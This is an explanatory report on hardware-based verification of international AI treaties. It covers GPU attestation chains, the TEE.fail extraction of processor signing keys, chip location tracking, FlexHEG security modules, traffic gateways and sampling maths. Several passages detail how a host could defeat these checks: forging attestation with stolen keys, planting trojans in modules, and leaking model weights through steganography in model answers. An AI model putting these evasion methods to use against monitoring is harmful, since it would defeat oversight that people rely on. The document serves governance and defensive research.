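The developers planned a trial of several months at Springfields, a British nuclear fuel factory, where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride pass through a portal. One box would copy the barcode reader's data and another the scale's. As the same barcodes reappeared, the inspector could calculate how much uranium had entered or left and how long each cylinder had stayed, though a single weight would not show whether a cylinder was full or which way it was going. An operator falsifying the data would have to keep both streams consistent for months. The calculations could also reveal more about the business than the operator expected.

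EDAS protects the data only from the point where its box joins the cable. At Springfields, the parties agreed to connect the box after the scale's control unit, which sends a weight only when the plant's system requests one. If someone had altered that unit, the box would copy and sign a false weight. Moving the connection closer to the sensor would leave fewer places to tamper, but the inspector would still have to authenticate the sensor.

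The box also stays in the operator's plant with its signing key inside. *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* (Johnston, Timmons and Warner, 2007) argues that seals and standard encryption do not protect safeguards data well enough, especially against physical attack. It proposes a cipher that combines simple substitution with a one-time pad, a random key used only once. For warhead measurements, the host would object to branching the data much earlier, because a copy taken near the detector would contain the secret spectrum.

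### Sealing in a hidden switch

A seal can only preserve what was in the machine when the inspector applied it, including any hidden switch that the first examination missed. If that examination left an 11% chance that the machine contained a switch, that chance would still be 11% after ten years of perfect custody.

Custody can also stop the host from removing a switch after using it. If the machine has held secrets and cannot leave the site, the inspector can at least seal it before the host has time alone with it. Keeping spare copies under joint seal lets the inspector re-examine them years later, when better methods may exist.

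## What AI chip attestation proves and how it has fared in use

A large AI data centre may hold tens of thousands of accelerators, too many for inspectors to seal and photograph as they can a few plutonium monitors. Remote attestation looks attractive for a treaty because each chip could report on itself over a network. Companies that rent out GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, already offer it as part of confidential computing, a set of protections meant to keep a customer's program and data secret even from the company running the server.

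### From the fused key to the signed report

Nvidia publishes only an outline of how attestation works on its GPUs. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University worked out much of the rest by intercepting messages between an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip before Blackwell, and the software that controls it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe the process, which has five main steps:

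1. During manufacture, someone burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Each chip has its own key, and nobody can change it afterwards. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, a small program fixed in the silicon loads the first piece of firmware, after checking Nvidia's signature on it. Later pieces go through similar checks. The chip also records a hash of the firmware, known as a measurement, which gives this stage the name "measured boot".
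3. The chip combines its fused secret with some of the measurements to make a second key, which signs the reports. Different firmware would therefore produce a different signing key.
4. The verifier, a program that the customer runs, follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has replaced the one on the server, and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid.
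5. The GPU sends a signed report containing 64 measurement records and the versions of its firmware and driver. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

The verifier sends a fresh random number with its request so that the host cannot replay an old report. This resembles Tolk's keyed hash but shows less, because the chip does not have to process its whole program again after receiving the number. The signature must therefore be recent, but the measurements may date from when the machine started.

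The GPU also depends on the server's main processor, usually made by Intel or AMD. The processor runs the customer's software in a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and signs its own report on the software it loaded at launch. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote customer has to check both this report and the GPU's.

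### Everyone the verifier has to trust

An inspector who relies on a valid signature still has to trust the chip's owner, along with many other people.

| Party | What the verifier relies on it to do | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chip designers | Leave no concealed function in the circuits that measure and sign | A genuine chip signs a false report |
| The factory, and whoever loads the keys | Build the design unchanged and keep no copy of a key | Another device impersonates the chip |
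| Holders of Nvidia's signing keys | Sign only honest firmware, certificates and reference values | Harmful firmware passes every check |
| Nvidia's online services | Give correct answers about certificates and firmware | The verifier accepts a chip it should reject, or rejects a good one |
| The processor's maker | Protect and measure the virtual machine | The customer's software runs without protection |
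| The server's maker | Add nothing to the board that interferes with start-up | Someone tampers with the chip before its checks begin |
| The verifier's programmers | Make the comparisons correctly | A bad report passes |
| Whoever reviewed the customer's software | Recognise what the approved software can do | An approved program does forbidden work |
| The chip's owner | Leave the hardware intact | The owner extracts a key or alters a measurement |

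Matching reference values show that the chip loaded firmware that Nvidia published, but not what that firmware does. Most of it is closed-source, so an inspector cannot read the code and reproduce the build, which the parties could do with a small warhead monitor.

It is unclear even which processor inside the chip handles attestation. Gu and colleagues found that a talk by Nvidia staff assigned it to one security processor and Nvidia's patents assigned it to another. They reasonably conclude that this makes no difference to a cloud customer, who has to trust both. But an inspector who wanted to photograph the root of trust under a microscope would need to know where it was.

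### A genuine chip and a permitted workload

If every check passes and every party in the table is honest, the inspector knows that a genuine chip is running known firmware. But the inspector still doesn't know whether anyone has trained a model above an agreed size, which is the kind of thing a treaty would cover. A GPU could train a forbidden model one day and answer customers' questions the next with the same firmware, and its reports would match.

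The processor's report comes closer to showing what the workload is, because it identifies the software in the virtual machine at launch. But an ordinary virtual machine can download and run almost any program afterwards. The report is useful evidence about the workload only if the approved software restricts what can run or keeps a log that the owner cannot alter.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
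| A genuine chip signed the report | A valid chain of certificates |
| The chip started with known firmware | Measurements that match the reference values |
| The processor launched approved software | The processor's own signed report |
| The chips ran only the declared workload | Software that restricts or logs everything they do |
| The workload was within the agreement | Tests of the model, data and code against the agreed rules |
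| No other chips did forbidden work | A complete count of chips and of the hours they worked |

Current attestation supports the first three claims. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list the fourth among the open research problems. Even if both sides could check the system software, someone would have to establish which code ran and where the models and data were, and the owner might have disguised them. They think security features inside chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any technical method, but they expect that a determined state could get around these features until research has made substantial progress.

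Accounting for chips is also demanding. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator shows what its chips did and argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. If a site with 100,000 GPUs could explain 95% of a year's chip-hours, the rest would equal 5,000 GPUs running all year. They give 5,000 chips as an example of a cluster that could join others in a large training run.

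### Why a treaty is harder than cloud computing

A cloud customer chooses the software and wants confirmation that the right copy is running on someone else's machine. Under a treaty, one state may both own the machine and write the software. The encryption that protects a customer's secrets from the operator would then hide a forbidden training run from the inspector.

The owner's motives also differ. A cloud company would risk its business by breaking into its own servers to read a customer's data, but a state that wanted to hide a military AI project would have much more to gain from breaking into its own.

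Nvidia designed its protections against a fairly strong opponent. According to Gu and colleagues, the opponent may control the server's software, intercept traffic between the processor and the GPU, try to load different firmware, or physically remove the GPU. The protections are not designed to stop an opponent who opens the chip's package to probe the circuits or memory inside. Gu and colleagues note that this attack is difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That is a good reason for a cloud customer not to worry, but a host with 100,000 GPUs could afford to ruin several hundred while its engineers learned how to do it.

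The H100 has also passed a US government evaluation for cryptographic equipment, at Level 2 on a scale that runs to Level 4, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. For physical protection, Level 2 mainly requires that tampering leave visible signs. Someone then has to visit and look for those signs, and the earlier experience with seals suggests that inspection does not always detect tampering.

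The chip's designer may also be on the owner's side. If Chinese inspectors relied on reports from Nvidia chips in an American data centre, the US government might be able to make Nvidia sign false firmware or issue a certificate for a device that was not a real GPU. Every check would then pass, even though nobody had attacked a chip. American inspectors would have the same problem with Chinese-designed chips in China. If those chips came from Nvidia instead, the Americans could be more confident in the design, but not that the hardware had been left unaltered since delivery.

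### Weaknesses in deployed systems

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the hardware protections that are supposed to let people trust computers they do not control. Their work showed that attackers with fewer resources than a state might also defeat the chips.

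Researchers with physical access to a server extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign attestation reports. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, puts the cost of the equipment at about $1,000, far less than the price of one AI server. The Intel machines they attacked counted as fully up to date.

The keys came from the processors, but the attack also undermines attestation for GPUs. A remote customer relies on the processor's report to confirm that the virtual machine controlling the GPU has its protections switched on. SecurityWeek reports that someone with the processor's keys could defeat Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI work without those protections. Under a treaty, the inspector could receive valid signatures for a protected system that did not exist.

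In its notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel acknowledges that the attack extends earlier work on older servers to its newer processors, but it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. Their position is defensible for a product sold to companies with guarded data centres, but under a treaty the guards would work for the party under suspicion.

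Seals, cameras and tamper-indicating enclosures could make physical access riskier for the host, but they would require much of the on-site work that attestation was supposed to save.

Other weaknesses could be exploited without opening a server. Unmitigated Risk lists a flaw that Google found in February 2025 in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode, the instructions that control a processor at the lowest level. The flaw let someone load malicious microcode on a machine using AMD's protections. Manufacturers can usually fix such flaws with an update, but an inspector would have to ask what a host had done before the update arrived.

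Gu and colleagues tested the H100's defences from the position of a hostile server operator. They tried to read about 4.2 million locations in the chip's control interface. With confidential computing on, nearly all returned zero, but 1,042 still returned data, and Nvidia has not published what most of these are for. The contents of commands between the processor and the GPU were encrypted, but some accompanying information was not. An operator might be able to make the system repeat, reorder or skip commands. The researchers could not assess one of the six data routes they studied because Nvidia keeps its software closed. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

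These results show gaps in protection, not a way to forge the GPU's report. The protection still falls short of the design rules for warhead monitors, which called for complete source code and no unexplained connections.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that Nvidia's H100 left its main memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypted both. But *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that on servers with the B300, a Blackwell chip, attestation did not cover the software that manages those links. The server's operator runs that software, and a customer cannot confirm which version is running or how it has connected the GPUs.

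Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips, so that the group can answer users' questions but cannot usefully join a large training run. An inspector could not confirm such a limit by attestation alone if it depended on how the operator had set up the links inside a B300 server.

### Locating a chip

Governments have so far shown more interest in where AI chips are than in what they compute. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's CSET, identifies location verification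 as a key proposal for enforcing the controls.

One method locates a chip by timing its signed reply to a question from a server at a known place. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives four milliseconds after the server sends its question, the chip is at most 600 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. The method can distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Shanghai, but cannot distinguish between data centres in the same city.

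Strictly speaking, the method locates the chip's secret key. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could send replies from an approved location while the chip worked elsewhere.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Rehman points out that periodic audits alone could satisfy this requirement, and that an owner who knew when the auditors were coming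 could prepare for them.

The industry has given mixed signals about whether the stricter options would work. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview that Representative Bill Foster, a supporter of the bill, gave to MIT Technology Review. Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a company can build a location check for honest customers without knowing whether it would resist a smuggler.

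By November 2026 senators were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures for the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but the Act was not yet law.

Meanwhile, Nvidia launched its own service in December 2025. Joining was optional, and the service could indicate which country a GPU was in (PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* describes this version). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. The service already covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

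Fleet Intelligence relies partly on a program that runs on the customer's own computers, and Nvidia uses its attestation service to check each GPU's integrity. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* notes that the attestation works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips but not on the H100's generation. A smuggler would not install the program. The service can help most when Nvidia knows which chips a customer should have and some of them stop reporting. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

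### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, two months after Cotton introduced the bill, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks and provide supporting documents, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against adding such features and against "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities".

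Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It was also responding to Americans who had proposed a way to disable exported chips remotely. It argued that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", because hackers could use one too.

The regulator apparently published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia had no practical way to prove that there was none. Like an inspector using host-supplied equipment, China had a foreign supplier's chip with closed firmware, and no amount of testing could rule out an unknown trigger.

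Washington would see a signed reply giving a chip's location as verification that an approved buyer still had the chip, but Beijing could see it as a hidden switch, though one that served the chip's foreign supplier and not its owner. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's objection when senators moved to add the three chip measures to the defence bill in July 2026.

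A Chinese owner of Nvidia chips would have to trust every future update as well as the chips themselves, because Nvidia can sign new firmware that changes what a chip does. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) repeats the company's assurance that its tracking service has no kill switch, and Nvidia can reasonably distinguish reporting a chip's location from being able to turn it off. But the service went from voluntary to compulsory for some customers in less than a year.

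A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would also worry about the same signing power, since an update could make the chips there report falsely. Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. For firmware, this could mean that no update would run without both governments' signatures, so neither government alone could use an update to add a kill switch or make the chips report falsely. Current Nvidia chips accept firmware with only Nvidia's signature, so this arrangement would need different hardware.

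## Proposals for verification modules on AI hardware that rival states could both trust

Researchers have proposed several kinds of verification hardware that two rival governments might both trust. Some would put a security module beside each accelerator. Others would leave the accelerators alone and monitor a data centre's network and power supply, or re-run samples of its work on a separate cluster. Most of the published designs have not been built.

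### A security module beside each accelerator

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", or FlexHEG, to AI accelerators so that states could verify an agreement without seeing each other's secrets. Its authors included Aarne, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and two people from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. A three-part study followed in June 2025. Its first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator, and a secure enclosure, which protects against physical tampering. The whole design would be open source, and the parties could update what the processor checks.

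Scher and Thiergart think the quickest version would be fitted to existing hardware. The module would share a tamper-proof box with a finished GPU or server. Data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through an interlock, where the guarantee processor could inspect and block it. The processor could save snapshots of the accelerator's memory for comparison with the work the host has declared. It could also encrypt the accelerator's messages so that only approved chips could read them. Opening the box would destroy the accelerator. The second part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also considers building the module into new chips, converting the network card, and changing only the firmware.

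The two governments could design the module together, but a factory in one country would probably make it, and the accelerator would still come from its usual maker. A host that controlled the module's factory could add a trojan that makes the module approve forbidden work. A host that controlled the accelerator's design could give the accelerator a second, hidden connection, or make it show false memory contents whenever the module takes a snapshot. An open design for the module would not protect against either change to the accelerator.

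*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes standard designs for international use. With a standard design, inspectors could compare every module with one agreed layout.

### Design review, delayering and firmware checks

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues divide securing verification hardware into four steps. The designer discloses the design, the inspector confirms that the hardware matches it, experts search it for weaknesses, and someone fixes what they find. If the designer works for the host, confirming that the hardware matches the design is not enough, because the design itself may contain a backdoor.

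One proposal for confirming a match is to delayer a random sample of chips, removing the layers one at a time and photographing each. The inspector then has to check that the layout corresponds to the agreed circuit. The inspector could instead repeat the original design process, but this can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a modern chip, and the same inputs may not produce the same layout twice. Either check would be much easier on a small module than on an accelerator.

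Delayering is slow, so Baker and colleagues suggest stripping several copies of a chip to different depths and photographing them at the same time. This works well if the copies are identical. But it helps a host that has subverted only some of them, because examiners will miss a change confined to one layer if they strip the altered copy to a different layer.

Firmware attestation is fairly straightforward if the hardware is sound. If it is not, malicious firmware can give a false report about itself, much as Thompson's compiler hid its own backdoor. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that examiners delayer and image the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part that runs first. They add that the host and inspector could emulate a correct start-up together to produce their own reference values, which the designer normally supplies, and could revoke the designer's signing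 key so that the designer could not approve new firmware alone.

The approved firmware also has to stay in place between checks. The inspector could send attestation requests at random times, or the chip could contain a counter that records every clock cycle run without approved firmware. Both methods depend on the chip's own circuits, so Baker and colleagues also suggest external power meters.

In April 2026, Ilhan and others at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a survey of these methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey's conclusion that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

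### A gateway that both sides can watch

Cankaya and colleagues respond with a design in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. Their gateway sits between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world and works as follows:

1. The data centre decrypts incoming traffic and passes it through the gateway, which must be the only route to the AI chips. Outgoing traffic takes the same route in reverse.
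2. A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as arbitrary numbers in its header. Some of these numbers have to be random for security. Each side's own device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the warden uses a combination of the two.
3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals very little.
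4. A processor that the inspector trusts calculates hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector.
5. Later, the inspector chooses hashes at random, and the host has to send the matching data to a protected facility for checking.

Passive glass splitters copy the light in the optical fibres. They contain no transistors or firmware, so there is little in them to subvert. The host can use the copies to confirm that the inspector receives only correct hashes, and the inspector can use them to confirm that the warden uses the agreed numbers. If the host has misreported one record in 1,000, an inspector who checks 3,200 records has a 96% chance of finding a misreported one.

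In an AI verification module, the inspector's processor may handle the host's secrets because the host monitors the only channel through which data is permitted to leave it. A hidden switch in either side's processor would have to produce a false output, which the other side could detect by repeating the calculation. Warhead monitors could not easily use this solution because they hide the raw data from the inspector's equipment as well as from the inspector.

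The host's best opportunity lies outside the gateway. It controls the building, so it could install a concealed cable or send signals by radio or through the power lines. It could also hide information in the AI models' ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that existing checks on those answers would still let through about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). At that rate, a site with 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the models' answers exactly reproducible would remove most of this leak, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published software for doing so in April 2026.

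The gateway makes it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building, but it does not prevent the run. Cankaya and colleagues have tested the idea only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect a hardware demonstration to take a small engineering team a few months, with fairly cheap parts, and they want security specialists to attack it.

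### Monitoring traffic and power inside the data centre

Monitors inside the cluster could gather evidence about the computation itself. Baker and colleagues would like to record traffic between individual chips, but those links carry around a terabyte per second, use proprietary technology and are often inside the same package as the chip. Links between servers are slower and easier to reach. Even there, a monitor would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to record random samples. Nobody had yet worked out how to tell from such samples whether the cluster ran only the declared program.

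Limiting the traffic avoids that problem. Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre with 128 groups of 128 H100 chips, in which each group can send only 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough to answer users' questions in text. If the host tried to train one very large model across all the groups, it could process about 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the data a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama.

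The inspector could check the limit by watching the cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. Either side could supply the equipment, but a host that supplied it could build in a way to lift the limit. The host could also switch to training methods that need less communication. In some newer methods, models spend most of their time generating practice material, which the limit would barely slow. The limit might also block legitimate uses such as video.

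Power sensors could be simple enough for both sides to examine thoroughly. The inspector would compare the measured power with what the declared work should need. The host could try to account for a secret job's power by declaring work that never ran, or by including pointless calculations in a declared program. One sensor per chip would mean making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise, making a secret job easier to hide.

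### Re-running samples of the work

The inspector could check whether a declared training run took place by having another cluster repeat part of it. The host would keep records, including the training data, the settings, the random seeds and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. The inspector would choose segments at random, and the host would send the records for those segments to the cluster. The cluster would repeat the segments and report only whether its results matched the host's.

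*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes combining such a data centre with specialised monitoring hardware. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector supplies and operates the computers. The host controls the outer room, blocks signals and checks that nobody carries data out.

The host can attack the records as well as the hardware. For example, it could submit a training program that copies in finished model weights instead of calculating them. Baker and colleagues suggest making the model's starting point and the order of its training data verifiably random, so that the host cannot prepare a convenient sequence. They acknowledge that researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments.

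Choosing the cluster's chips is harder. Exact results often depend on the chip model, so the inspector may need the same kind of chip as the host uses, perhaps from a maker in the host's country. Scher and Thiergart say that both sides would need confidence that none of the many companies in the supply chain had inserted a weakness. They say this could be a major technical task involving "years of collaboration", and note that existing open-source processors are far slower than leading AI chips. They also say that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with insecure chips.

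*Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* (Cankaya) describes a re-run facility containing a copy of the host's hardware that the inspector does not trust. The copy receives only the inputs, so it cannot repeat the answer the host claimed. The inspector's own device, which can be of a different make, also checks the result by doing an approximate version of the calculation. This is a sensible way around the supply problem. But if the host built the same trojan into the original chips and the copy, both could produce the same false result, and the approximate check would catch it only if the error was large.

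### Development times and costs

| Design | Who would supply it | What a cheating host could subvert | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module added to existing hardware | A factory working from a joint design | The module, or a hidden connection that bypasses it | 1–3 years |
| New chips with stronger security | The accelerator's maker | Any circuit in the chip | 2–5 years, including replacing the existing stock |
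| Gateway | Each side supplies the processors it relies on | The building, or the AI models' answers | A few months for a demonstration |
| Bandwidth limits | Either side, with inspectors watching | The network equipment, or extra links | Under 2 years |
| Power and other sensors | Both sides examine an agreed design | The declarations that explain the readings | 1–3 years |
| Re-run cluster | The inspector, or both sides together | The training records, or chips from its own makers | 1–5 years |

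Except for the gateway's, these estimates come from Scher and Thiergart in November 2024 and assume strong political support. They may be optimistic for anything that rivals have to develop together. The AVNG plutonium system took more than seven years, although it was far simpler than an AI data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists protected execution on accelerators as needing research before governments could use it in this way, and describes it as better suited to checks on a single GPU than on a whole frontier training run.

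Replacing insecure chips would be by far the largest cost. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which would cost about $600 billion at the same price. By comparison, Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for this and related hardware. Devices that work with existing chips therefore have a strong cost advantage, even if their results are less certain.

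### Whether several layers can make up for untrusted chips

Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually verify an agreement with six largely independent layers: features inside chips, network monitors, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Any one layer, if fully developed, could in principle be enough to verify the agreement. If the host has subverted its chips, the inspector can still rely on the other five layers, which do not depend on data from the chips.

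This is a good reason not to make a treaty depend on attestation. But the three technical layers are less independent than they look, because they may all send their data to the same trusted cluster for analysis. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers were independent, all three would miss the same violation 12.5% of the time. If the host also had a 20% chance of subverting the shared cluster, and this defeated all three layers, they would miss 30% of violations. The inspector could reduce this risk by using separate clusters with chips from different makers.

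The layers that rely on people are easier to start and do not require anyone to authenticate a chip. They can also expose an attack on the hardware, since many engineers would have to know about a change to a chip's design. But a state can choose loyal staff and involve only a few of them. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, but a future secret project might need far fewer.

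### A case with 100,000 modules

Suppose two states have designed a security module together, and the host's factory makes every unit. The host installs one beside each of 100,000 accelerators and plans to use 5,000 of those accelerators for a secret training run, so it must subvert at least 5% of the modules. Before installation, inspectors take a random sample of modules home for imaging, while other inspectors and cameras guard the rest.

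The table shows the chance that the inspector finds at least one subverted module, under three assumptions about the examination.

| Modules imaged | Examiners recognise every subverted module | Examiners recognise each one half the time, independently | Half of all trojan designs are invisible to examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 78% | 48% |
| 120 | 99.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 600 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 50% |

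The last column is probably the most realistic for a capable host, which would put the same carefully chosen trojan in every subverted module. If the examiners' method cannot detect that trojan, imaging more modules does not help. The inspector gains more from a second imaging method, or from a joint design without lookalike cells, than from a larger sample.

Imaging this many small chips is feasible. If each module's chip covers 10 mm² and uses 28 nm technology, one microscope working at the speed of the earlier German and Belgian study would need about 16 days to photograph one chip's bottom layer. Ten microscopes could photograph that layer on 60 chips in about three months. The wiring layers would take longer.

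The inspector can gain a further advantage by also assigning modules to accelerators at random. Suppose the secret run needs complete servers with eight accelerators each, and one unsubverted module is enough to expose or block a server. If the host has subverted 5% of the modules, it will almost certainly get no server in which all eight are subverted. To get enough servers for 5,000 accelerators, it would have to subvert about 69% of all the modules. Examiners who never miss a subverted module would then have a 97% chance of finding one after imaging only three modules.

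Repairs could undo this. Cankaya and colleagues cite a rate of about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, or about 48 a day at this site. If every repair required a new module and the host chose the replacements, it could install 5,000 subverted modules where it needed them in about three and a half months. The inspector therefore also has to draw the spares at random and keep imaging some of them. Even then, untampered modules would not detect a hidden connection in the accelerators.

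### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The clearest difference between warhead monitors and modules for AI accelerators is complexity. A warhead monitor can use a processor with a few thousand transistors, but an accelerator module has to process a lot of data quickly. Cankaya points out that even a device that only reads the light in a fibre needs a complex signal processor. Nuclear designers' rule of leaving out every unnecessary function still applies to the module, but the accelerator beside it will remain too complex to examine fully.

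There are too many AI chips for inspectors to examine each one, but they can examine a random sample. A host may need only one subverted monitor to hide a warhead, while a large secret training run needs thousands of subverted modules, so a random sample of modules is much more likely to include a subverted one. A gateway further reduces the number of devices to inspect. Cankaya estimates that a site with 100,000 GPUs needs a connection of only about 400 gigabits per second, which one or two commercial devices could handle.

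A warhead monitor can stay sealed between short measurements, but AI hardware runs for months and often needs repairs. Long use also gives the inspector more chances to detect cheating, because a host that is secretly training a model has to keep its power readings, network traffic and records consistent the whole time, and the inspector can check any of them at a random moment.

Software updates are a larger problem for AI verification modules than for warhead monitors. A warhead monitor could run the same short program for decades, and the parties could compare it with the same golden copy throughout. AI methods change quickly, and one of FlexHEG's main attractions is that its rules can be updated. Each update would need a new review, and a flaw in the unchangeable part of the firmware might mean replacing the modules.

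AI secrets may not last as long as warhead secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that what inspectors learn about an AI project could be out of date within months or a couple of years if progress is fast, whereas warhead designs stay sensitive for decades. But many AI secrets belong to companies, so a government that agreed to disclose a chip's layout might first have to persuade the chip's designer and manufacturer, which could be in different countries.

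Destructive sampling is much easier for AI hardware than for AVNG, a single room-sized machine, because AI chips are mass-produced. Destroying 60 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $1.8 million, compared with $3 billion for the 100,000 at the site. Unused modules contain no secrets about the host's models, so the host has less reason to stop the inspector from taking them.

Switching chips off is also a simple fallback for AI verification, because a chip without power cannot train anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify well enough, and inspectors to confirm that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same option when they conclude that inspectors could control known data centres. Shutting chips down would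 be expensive, since they might be doing valuable permitted work, but inspectors would not have to trust anything inside them.
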